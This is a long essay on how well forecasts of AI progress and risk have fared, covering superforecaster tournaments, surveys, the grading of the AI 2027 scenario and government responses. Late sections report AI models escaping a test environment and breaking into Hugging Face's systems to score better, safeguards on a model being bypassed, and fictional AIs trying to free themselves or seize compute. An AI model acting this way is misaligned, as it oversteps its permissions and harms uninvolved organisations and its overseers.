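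The superforecasters as a group expected slower AI progress than the experts, which is one reason to expect less danger this century. When the institute asked participants to assume human-level AI by 2070, the median superforecaster's estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median expert's rose from 2% to 6%. The superforecasters' median was still well below the experts' under this assumption, so their different expectations about the speed of progress explain only part of the disagreement.

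Some of the teams' arguments that Hadshar lists are about institutions, such as whether governments will regulate AI well enough to reduce the risk and whether people will give it control of critical systems because doing so is more efficient. A score on a mathematics test has little bearing on either question.

### A search for questions that would change minds

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group, in a format called an adversarial collaboration. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. It asked them to look for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about the danger. Open Philanthropy funded the project, and its staff and other effective altruists suggested the concerned participants. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project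 and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The concerned group and the sceptics estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group's estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because institutions had done better than they expected, not because of the sceptics' arguments. Policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023.

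To find good cruxes, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how far each possible answer to a question would move a person's estimate of the risk. For example, a concerned participant at 25% might see a 20% chance of some reassuring development by 2030. Her estimate would fall to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. Weighted by their chances, the two revised estimates must average 25%, or she should already change her current one. A sceptic at 1% might see a 20% chance of an alarming development that would raise her estimate to 3.37%, and her estimate would fall to 0.41% without it. At least half of each group had a question about as informative as these, but seldom the same question. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about progress in making AI safe, while the sceptics' were about whether AI would help to create lethal technologies or try to seize power.

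The best question for both groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find by 2030 that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but would take a demonstration seriously, and the concerned group would worry somewhat less if years passed without one. The institute still expects the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair by only roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

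The gap is hard to close because most of it concerns what happens after 2030. The concerned group gave an 88% chance, and the sceptics 90%, that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. They also differed on how well society would respond to the danger.

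Readers disagreed about what to conclude from the superforecasters' not being persuaded. One argued that if smart, careful people with no stake in the matter study a long argument for weeks and stay unmoved, the argument is probably weak. Another replied that the institute had picked these superforecasters because they were sceptical, so it was unsurprising that they were still sceptical at the end. The first reader then pointed to the 2022 tournament, which had not selected superforecasters for their views, and where they had hardly changed their minds either. That is a good answer about superforecasters in general, but it doesn't show whether skill at questions that resolve in months helps much with this one.

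Another reader objected to the definition of existential catastrophe, which required extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. He thought that if AI took power, the economy would probably boom and some people would survive, so the definition covered only about a quarter of the disasters he had in mind. The institute had also asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, so the gap remained very large even under a broader definition.

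Most of the cruxes, including the one about METR, will resolve by 2030. If the concerned group's forecasts for 2030 prove more accurate, that will be evidence that the group understands AI progress, but the institute leaves open how much anyone should then trust the group's estimates for 2100.

### Junior AI professionals forecast 2025

Around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast what would happen in AI by the end of 2025 in a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. The survey included several questions about companies and the public that have already resolved. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Respondents were typically early in their careers. Half expected machines to outperform people at every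 task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as extinction.

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
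| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters were mostly right about the tests and had mixed results on everything else. On all five tests, the median forecast was much closer to the actual result than a forecast of no change would have been. Some respondents had help, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3 had already scored 24% on FrontierMath and about 72% on SWE-bench.

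They did worse at forecasting AI's effects on the world. Even this group, which expected faster progress than almost anybody, forecast only about half of the companies' actual revenue. The starting figure was partly out of date, but Epoch AI estimates that correcting it would have raised the forecast only to about $19 billion. They also expected the American public to become much more worried about technology than it did.

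The survey's respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance that the rating for acting autonomously would do the same, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose. The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time.

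These forecasts were partly about an institution, because the company graded itself. Some respondents wrongly assumed that AI companies would avoid publishing alarming results, and Epoch AI thinks this is one reason they guessed too low on both Cybench and the weapons rating. That assumption probably accounts for the smaller part of the error on weapons, because many respondents also doubted that a model could give a novice useful help.

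### The belief that AI is always overhyped

Underestimates like these surprise people who have heard that AI researchers always overpromise. Muehlhauser (2016) investigated this belief for Open Philanthropy by tracing famous predictions to their original sources.

He found that it fits the years from 1956 to 1973 best. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that in 1978 machines would begin designing better machines and take over the problems of science. By 1970 Good had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years.

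But several of the best-known forecasts, as usually quoted, are worse than what the forecasters meant. People often quote Simon's 1960 statement that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". In the same passage he explained which jobs people would keep because machines would have less of an advantage in them. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot that could barely travel down a straight corridor was fit to explore the moon for months on its own.

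In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years and 42% thought they would take more than 50. After about 1973, few experts discussed such machines as a medium-term prospect. Muehlhauser thinks the second wave of excitement, in the early 1980s, was about useful programs for narrow tasks. The claim that AI is always overhyped therefore fits only some prominent people in one period. Muehlhauser also found that about 70% of a widely used collection of AI forecasts came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. This makes the collection weak evidence of what the whole field believed.

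### Why audits of AI forecasts disagree

Recent audits contradict one another for similar reasons. In a yearly review, *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor checked notable public predictions about 2025 and found that nine of the 12 she marked had overestimated AI. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor marked Amodei's claim false "in the relevant sense", since she did not think lines of code were the right measure. She had underestimated AI in one of her own predictions. She warned that people who expect AI to be impressive are more likely than others to make bold claims about the near future.

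Benjamin Todd reached the opposite verdict in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had underestimated it by less. Those who had been too optimistic were mostly leaders of AI companies, and they were only slightly off. Advances they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

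Much of Todd's evidence comes from a newer panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which he joined in August 2025. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd attributes his early misses to two errors. He could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as small, although on many tests it takes about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

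Taylor and Todd can both be right because they scored different people. Taylor scored claims that had attracted attention, while Todd relied largely on panels and surveys, where people answer even if they have nothing exciting to say. Each side of an argument about AI can therefore accurately cite an audit that supports it.

The result of an audit also depends on its date. For example, ten people might each predict a different year, from 2025 to 2034, for a breakthrough that comes in 2028. At the end of 2027, three of their forecasts would have come due, all of them too early, and an auditor would report that people expect AI to advance faster than it does. Nobody could know yet that six of the ten had predicted too late a year.

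Forecasts about the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous unsolved questions in mathematics, may be a similar case. One prediction that Taylor marked false gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of them in 2025. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem of this kind. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one, which Todd calls an apparent success because confirming it could take years. If the solution holds up, the failed prediction was nine months early and the researchers' median was about 28 years late. The person who said 60% still gets a Brier penalty of 0.36, because being wrong only about the timing, one of the excuses Tetlock's experts used, doesn't make a prediction correct. But an audit that covers only 2025 will include his error and leave out the researchers'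 much larger one.

Todd's audit has the reverse problem. Many of his forecasts are for the end of 2026, but he scored them in October. By then a forecast could already have proved too low, but none could be proved too high until the year ended. His own guess of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue rate may turn out to be too high. This bias can't account for an error as large as 32% against 94%, but it does affect a count of the forecasts that were too slow. The misses are also less independent than they look, since most come from the same faster trend.

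How well forecasters did again depends on what they were forecasting. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and they were right. The AI Digest respondents overestimated public concern, and the tournament's participants overestimated hydrogen and carbon capture. The claim that people underestimate AI is well supported for test scores and company revenue since 2024, but much less so for AI's effects on the rest of society.

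The institute's panel avoids some of these problems because experts, superforecasters and the public all answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes. After 2026 ends, its forecasts for the end of that year can be checked for both overestimates and underestimates.

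## AI 2027 and the grading of a scenario

The Forecasting Research Institute asks about one quantity at a time in its surveys. A scenario joins many predictions into one story, which makes them easier to picture and harder to score. The best-known scenario about AI is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander published it in April 2025.

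The story follows OpenBrain, an imaginary company that stands for whichever American company is in the lead. It uses its AI systems to speed up its research. By March 2027 they can do the work of the best human programmers faster, and cheaply enough for the company to run many copies. By December they are much better than the best people at every mental task. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about two months behind when OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest system is working against them. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the company races on and one in which it slows down.

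### A story, not a median

When the team published AI 2027, they said that 2027 was the single most likely year for such systems and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for the superhuman programmer was 2030. If 2027 passes without one, the story will have failed, but that would still be consistent with his forecast.

In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said he and his co-authors had wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. A vaguer story would be more likely to come true, but he thought specific hypotheses were worth having even when each was unlikely. Kokotajlo hoped the scenario would "rhyme with reality" when he introduced it on an online forum.

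Adding details to a scenario lowers the chance that all of it comes true. Suppose a story contains 20 independent details, each with a 90% chance of happening. On average 18 will happen, but the chance that all 20 do is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Real details tend to succeed or fail together, which raises that chance a little. If progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each detail has a 95% chance in a fast world and 85% in a slow one, the chance of all 20 is about 20%.

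Writing a story one step at a time, as the team did, can also make it too fast. Suppose a milestone requires four steps, each with a 60% chance of taking 3 months and a 40% chance of taking 12. A writer who always picks the more likely duration will place the milestone 12 months out. The chance of that is only 0.6^4, or 13%, and the median is 30 months. This may partly explain why the team's medians were later than the dates in their story.

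Kokotajlo published an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021. It gave a year-by-year account of the next five years. Alexander reviewed it in *Introducing AI 2027* and joked that Kokotajlo "got it all right" before listing some exceptions. Kokotajlo had expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He had also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which did not happen. The team credits him with predicting, more than a year before ChatGPT, training runs that cost $100 million and models that reason step by step.

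This is an impressive record, but Alexander was grading a co-author in a post that promoted their new scenario. A fair grade would also compare Kokotajlo's forecasts with a baseline, such as what other well-informed people expected in 2021. His three errors were dating two developments too late and overestimating AI's effect on society, and later forecasters made the same kinds of mistake.

### How to compute a pace

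In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared real progress with the scenario by giving each quantity a "pace of progress". A value of 1 means the quantity changed as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast.

In its simplest form, the pace is the actual change divided by the predicted change. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, a gain of 13 points. The best actual score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points, so the pace was 2.5/13, or 0.19.

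OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. AI 2027 predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI took six months, until October, to reach that value, so its valuation grew at about a third of the predicted pace. Its annualized revenue exceeded the forecast, reaching about $20 billion at the end of 2025 against a predicted $18 billion.

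Lifland and Kokotajlo then grouped the predictions into categories and averaged across them. This gave 58% to 66%, depending on the kind of average, which they summarised as about 65%. Counting all 15 predictions equally would have given a higher mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. If those seven were exactly on pace, the other eight must have averaged 53%.

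To convert a pace into a date, the team divides the time an event takes in the scenario by the pace. In the scenario, programmers' work is fully automated around the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 1.75/0.65, or 2.7 years, which puts it at the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved that date to mid-2028 because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly later on.

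By July 2026 they had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%. A month later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90%. Without the adjustment for slower growth, that range puts automated programming between March and October 2027.

### How much the graders had to decide

Forecasters who grade themselves have a reason to be generous. To their credit, Lifland and Kokotajlo published their spreadsheet, reported their misses and chose the weighting that gave them the lower score. But the result still depends on many choices that another grader could have made differently.

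Grading AI 2027 involves choosing between the prediction readers saw and a corrected one that is closer to what the team believed. Both predict growth in METR's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. The 80% time horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace predicted in the graph the team originally shared, but that graph contained an error. Against a central path from the team's April 2025 model, it was growing at 1.04 times the predicted pace.

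The results are also hard to interpret because the forecast started from a wrong estimate. The team scored badly on "uplift" in AI research, which is how much faster people work with AI than without it, mainly because their estimate for early 2025 was too high. When they made it, METR had not yet published an experiment in which programmers took longer with AI tools. AI Futures Project told a reader that its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. The low pace is therefore partly due to the earlier overestimate. Uplift is also still poorly measured. METR later estimated that AI sped up programming by a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, but thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part in the study. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees gave an average estimate of 4.

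In August 2026, AI Futures Project also changed the list of quantities, dropping the predictions for mid-2025 test scores and for computing power in late 2025. The test scores included SWE-bench, one of the slowest quantities, so removing them raises the average. Removing the computing predictions probably lowers it. The team called these changes minor, but they mean that the 65% and 70–90% figures do not measure quite the same thing.

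The team's biggest miss was a survey measure of how many people see AI as an important problem, which had shown no progress. They wondered whether they should have picked a different measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier. A reader of the forum copy of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) replied that the team's impression was biased because they mostly hear from people who care about AI. A member of the team agreed that, without other evidence, people should trust the survey over the team's impressions. He also repeated a suggestion that public awareness should never have counted towards the pace, because AI doesn't advance faster when more people worry about it. That seems right for a forecast of when machines will automate research, though the measure still belongs in a grade of the scenario.

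Some verdicts are too loose to be proven wrong. AI 2027 predicted that China's best models would be about six months behind America's. One published copy of the August update reports a gap of about seven months and the other reports about four, but both call the prediction "basically right".

The grade also depends on which company is compared with OpenBrain, the scenario's leading company. The scenario gave OpenBrain annualized revenue of $55 billion by the end of 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put OpenAI at over $40 billion in late August. Assuming steady growth from $18 billion, the scenario implied about $38 billion by then, so OpenAI was slightly ahead. In Todd's audit, OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in July, which suggests that Anthropic had probably passed $55 billion five months early.

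### What the scenarios said about institutions

Most of the graded quantities concern technology and money. Both scenarios also include claims about governments, companies and the public, which need a separate grade.

| Claim | Date in the story | Precise enough to grade? | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US restricts chip exports to China (2021 scenario) | Mid-2024 | Yes | Happened in late 2022 |
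| AI-generated propaganda rises (2021 scenario) | By 2026 | Partly | Did not appear, according to Alexander |
| The leading company can keep out top criminal hackers and disloyal staff | Mid-2026 | Partly | Probably not |
| China begins to nationalise AI research | Mid-2026 | Yes | No sign of it |
| Chinese spies step up plans to steal OpenBrain's model | Mid-2026 | No, it would be secret | Unknown |
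| 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | Late 2026 | Yes | Open until 31 December |
| The Defense Department "quietly but significantly" expands its AI contracts | Late 2026 | No | Cannot be graded |

The clearest miss in AI 2027 is its forecast about China. In the scenario, China's leader sets up a system for companies to share their research, and a collective led by DeepCent soon controls almost half of the country's AI computing power. A secure site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant receives most of the new chips. The team wrote in August that they were not experts on China but would probably have heard if this had happened.

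A pace is not very informative for an event that either happens or doesn't, such as China nationalising its AI companies. AI 2027 put the start of nationalisation about 15 months after publication. By December 2026, 20 months had passed without it, so the pace can be at most 15/20, or 0.75. That is equally consistent with China being a little behind schedule and with China never nationalising the companies.

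The claim about security uses a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute. In AI 2027, OpenBrain begins 2026 at level 2 and reaches level 3 by the middle of the year. The team doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had reached level 3, because neither was secure against current AI agents, though they thought the companies might do better if judged only on preventing theft of the models themselves. RAND's levels describe human attackers such as criminal gangs, so the scenario's criteria did not settle how to classify an AI attacker.

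*AI #195*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly news digest, lists a protest at Anthropic on 19 November, which wouldn't count because the scenario specified Washington. The same issue mentions a partnership between OpenAI and NATO, which a generous grader might count towards the claim about military contracts, although NATO is not the Defense Department.

*AI 2027* describes no new regulation of AI before 2027. The American government takes partial control of OpenBrain only in October 2027, after a whistleblower leaks a memo to the press. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, senators were already calling for action on AI by late November 2026, so Washington seems to have paid attention sooner than in the story. But a story cannot mention everything, and leaving out regulation is not the same as forecasting that there will be none.

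The scenario did worse on institutions than on technology, though the comparison is rough because so few of its claims can be graded. Its errors show no consistent bias. It was too optimistic about security at the companies, expected more from the Chinese government than it has done so far, and may have expected too little from the American one.

### How supporters and critics use the grades

An early outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found the predictions for mid-2025 "substantially vindicated" and only about a month late. That result is closer to 65% than it sounds. If something due five months after publication arrives in six, its pace is 5/6, or 83%, of what was predicted. Critics can therefore describe the same one-month delay as progress that was a sixth too slow.

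Even a perfect grade for 2025 and 2026 would provide little evidence about the intelligence explosion that AI 2027 describes in 2027. The early part of the scenario relies heavily on extending existing trends, and someone who expects those trends to continue without an explosion would have predicted much the same. The likelihood ratio between the two views is therefore close to 1 until AI begins to speed up its own development.

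In November 2026 METR reported evidence that this had begun. After an investigation inside Anthropic, it estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused most of the increase. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic had apparently crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

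Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put the world five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, even their most aggressive model had assigned less than a 4% chance to an effect that large by November, for a Brier penalty of at least 0.92. Every member of the team now expected AI to outperform the best human researchers at AI research by the end of 2027. Three months before the update, they had graded the world as running behind the scenario overall.

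The new evidence comes from one company, and METR's range is wide. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that some key findings were redacted, so outsiders cannot check them.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam used other companies' records to reach the opposite conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents working alone completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35%. On a path as fast as the scenario's, the team's 2025 model predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will complete 80% of tasks that take about three working weeks. Naam estimates that the predicted time horizons are more than a hundred times longer than the real ones at OpenAI and Google.

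This is a strong criticism of the tests as evidence about real work, but it is a little unfair as a grade, because the team was forecasting results on METR's tests, which are tidier than real work, and its forecasts were close. Epoch AI made a related point about its own survey, that people who expect the same test scores can still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, because some think the scores are weaker evidence of it. Naam's evidence also doesn't refute METR's. A company might double its speed with agents that fail most half-day tasks if they do shorter ones quickly, and Naam had little data from Anthropic.

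In *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), another sceptic made a rival forecast that at the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary would have happened and AI would still not be "meaningfully self-improving". METR's report seems to be evidence against the second claim, but a doubling of speed at one company may not count as "meaningful", and the forecast runs for another year.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and wrote that past predictive failures are not what is important. That is partly true for someone planning for 2027, but past failures are also the best guide to how far to trust the next forecast, and the AI 2027 team's expectations have swung widely. Their dates moved later during 2025, and by February 2026 Kokotajlo's median for automated programming was 2029. By August his median had moved earlier, to November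 2027, while Lifland's was still January 2030. Three months later they had all moved to 2027 for a harder milestone, and a single report was the biggest reason.

In August the AI 2027 team admitted that they had never settled whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and that some members had assumed no such slowdown. They decided to make future forecasts conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. This makes the forecasts clearer, but they no longer account for how institutions might act. If governments or companies deliberately slow AI down in 2027, nobody will be able to score the team's dates.

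## Forecasts of how governments and the public would respond to AI risk

The AI 2027 team now leaves governments' response out of its forecasts, but Luke Muehlhauser (2013), Yudkowsky (2017), Marius Hobbhahn (2022) and Matthew Barnett (2023) each published a view of how people would react as AI became more dangerous. Their views mix three questions: whether people would pay attention, whether governments would pass laws, and whether those laws would be adequate to the danger. Each question needs its own score, because a forecaster can be right about attention and wrong about laws.

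### Muehlhauser's argument for hope

Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, asked whether the world's top decision-makers (its "elites") would manage the arrival of human-level AI without special efforts by people like Yudkowsky. He sketched an argument that they would, without endorsing it. The argument's structure came from Carl Shulman.

- Visible signals will probably come before human-level AI, because new ideas usually need years of small improvements, and performance in fields such as speech and vision has mostly risen smoothly.
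- If elites see signals, they will probably take safety measures. They dealt with the risk from asteroids and spent heavily on climate change, and even a selfish leader has reason to avoid an AI disaster.
- If elites take safety measures, the measures will be enough. Leaders can find good experts by simple rules, such as looking for Nobel prizes, and early AI systems can help make later ones safe.

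Muehlhauser doubted all three steps of the argument. He saw more than a 10% chance that no visible signals would come, thought that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and expected their measures to fall short. Because the argument needs every step to hold, moderate doubts about each can make its conclusion unlikely. If, for illustration, the steps have chances of 85%, 70% and 40%, the chance that this route leads to safety is only 24%, even though attention and some action are both likely.

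In a follow-up, *Elites and AI*, Muehlhauser answered his own question with "probably not" and collected other people's opinions. Christiano expected the approach of human-level AI to become fairly clear, perhaps years in advance, and governments to worry more about safety as it did. The cryptographer Wei Dai imagined elites scrambling at the last minute to slow AI down, probably too late to make a difference. The economist James Miller feared that rival countries would race to build superhuman AI even if they understood that haste could destroy the world.

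Christiano was an optimist and Wei Dai a pessimist, but both described elites who notice the danger and try to address it. They disagreed about whether the concern would come in time, so a burst of official concern would barely favour either forecast over the other.

### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

Yudkowsky's October 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can do roughly any mental task a person can. It opens with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, compared with only 10% for students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke.

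Yudkowsky concluded that people who see smoke hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish, not because they doubt that there is a fire. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but an alarm lets people leave without embarrassment because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He predicted that nothing would do the same for AGI, and that there would never be a time before the end when everyone knew AGI was close and could act on it without embarrassment. People would always be able to argue about the evidence, as they had when a computer beat the best human players at Go and some concluded that Go was easier than they had thought. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted his warning that people who wait for an alarm would, in the average case, not act "until after it's essentially over".

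Yudkowsky's forecast is difficult to refute because he allowed that signs might become blatant "very soon before the end". If an alarm does seem to ring, his supporters can say that the end must be near. A critic could prove them wrong only if years passed without the end arriving after everyone had agreed that AGI was close.

One part of the forecast can be checked, and it has held up badly. In 2023 many leading AI scientists signed a public statement that AI might cause human extinction, and the heads of the largest AI companies now discuss the danger openly, so few people risk looking foolish by mentioning it. But there is still no common knowledge that AGI is imminent. In late 2026 Naam and the AI 2027 team disagreed about how close it was after looking at the same test results.

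### Hobbhahn's forgotten incidents

In December 2022 Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, published *The next decades might be wild* (Hobbhahn, 2022), a story modelled on Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like". Hobbhahn predicted that before 2030 overworked officials would chase scams and privacy problems and be unable to pass any "foundational legislation". Long-term risks would rarely get on the agenda because voters would not care about them. AI safety would also get caught up in the culture wars, so each sensible bill would pass only after legislators had loaded it with unrelated demands.

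In the 2030s of Hobbhahn's story, someone uses a stolen AI model to make a pathogen that kills about 1,000 people. Governments pass no major law in response, and the public forgets within a week. A chatbot tries to found a cult whose members will free it, and a medical AI breaks into other people's computers to get more processing power. Hobbhahn wrote that people would forget such events as quickly as they forget an oil spill, and that politicians' posts and celebrities' love lives would soon replace them in the news. The public eventually demands regulation, but governments respond with laws that "basically achieve nothing".

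Hobbhahn had little confidence in the exact scenario. In April 2023 he added that many of the events he had placed in the 2030s might happen before 2030.

Stefan Schubert, who had earlier described "sleepwalk bias", thought it implausible that the public would be indifferent. He argued that people understand oil spills, so one spill does not make them expect many more. He thought they would be much more frightened by harm from a new and poorly understood technology that becomes more powerful every year.

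### Barnett's forecast of sensible rules

Barnett went further than Schubert. In autumn 2023, soon after President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety, he wrote that society would give AI something close to the attention and diligence it deserves. He cited the order, a summit on AI safety in Britain, hearings in Congress and the scientists' statement about extinction. All of this had happened while AI was still fairly harmless, so he expected rules to become stricter as AI grew more powerful.

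He did not expect perfect rules, but he worried more that legislators would act hastily and with a poor understanding of the technology. He thought they had done so with a 1998 US copyright law that banned bypassing copy protection even when the copying was legal.

Barnett also made the only numerical forecast of government action among the four. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, had told him not to count on governments adopting any system of tests that would still work on an AI that was deliberately deceiving its testers. Barnett replied that there was a 60% to 90% chance that the United States would adopt safety regulations before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Such rules might, for example, require companies to test a model in a simulated world or use a second model as a lie detector. Barnett posted a question on a betting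 market with more detailed conditions.

His forecast of 60% to 90% will earn a Brier penalty of 0.01 to 0.16 if the rules arrive and 0.36 to 0.81 if they do not. A range that wide lets a forecaster later choose the end that scores better, so it is fairest to score him at the midpoint of 75%.

### Government action before July 2026

Barnett's best piece of evidence was Biden's order requiring companies developing the most advanced AI to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. According to *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), Trump's technology officials wanted to speed up American AI, and his main advisers were sceptical of safety concerns, especially when people used them to argue for regulation.

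Other governments went further. The European Union's AI Act came into force in 2024, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for breaking the Act's rules. But the EU has delayed parts of the law. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, originally due in August 2026 and August 2027, would start in December 2027 and August 2028. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois passed laws requiring developers of the most advanced models to report serious safety incidents.

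The Trump administration then changed course, before any AI had escaped and attacked another company. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that it alarmed national security officials and financial regulators. In early June, Trump signed an order inviting companies to give the government 30 days to test new models before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing system. But later that week, after Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Fable, the public version of Mythos, the government put export controls on both models, and Anthropic had to switch them off for everybody. The government lifted the controls two weeks later, once Anthropic strengthened the safeguards. Kahn and Forlini write that OpenAI also said the government had asked it to hold back the first release of one of its models.

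These actions make it hard to score forecasts by counting laws. An administration that opposed regulation kept two leading models off the market for two weeks without any new law, so a count of statutes would leave this out. But the same administration or the next can drop such discretionary measures, as happened with Biden's order.

### The Hugging Face incident, month by month

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI models when the models escaped from the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told the models to do this, and they seem to have done it to score better on the test.

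*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, describes the incident as the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved organisation's systems entirely on their own. Because the damage was limited, the incident fits the usual idea of a warning shot, and it is the best test so far of forecasts about how governments respond to one.

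Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, called for mandatory independent safety tests. On 23 July the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to let the government restrict or shut down dangerous AI models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Moran had already introduced a bill in June on reporting AI incidents, according to *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the think tank CNAS.

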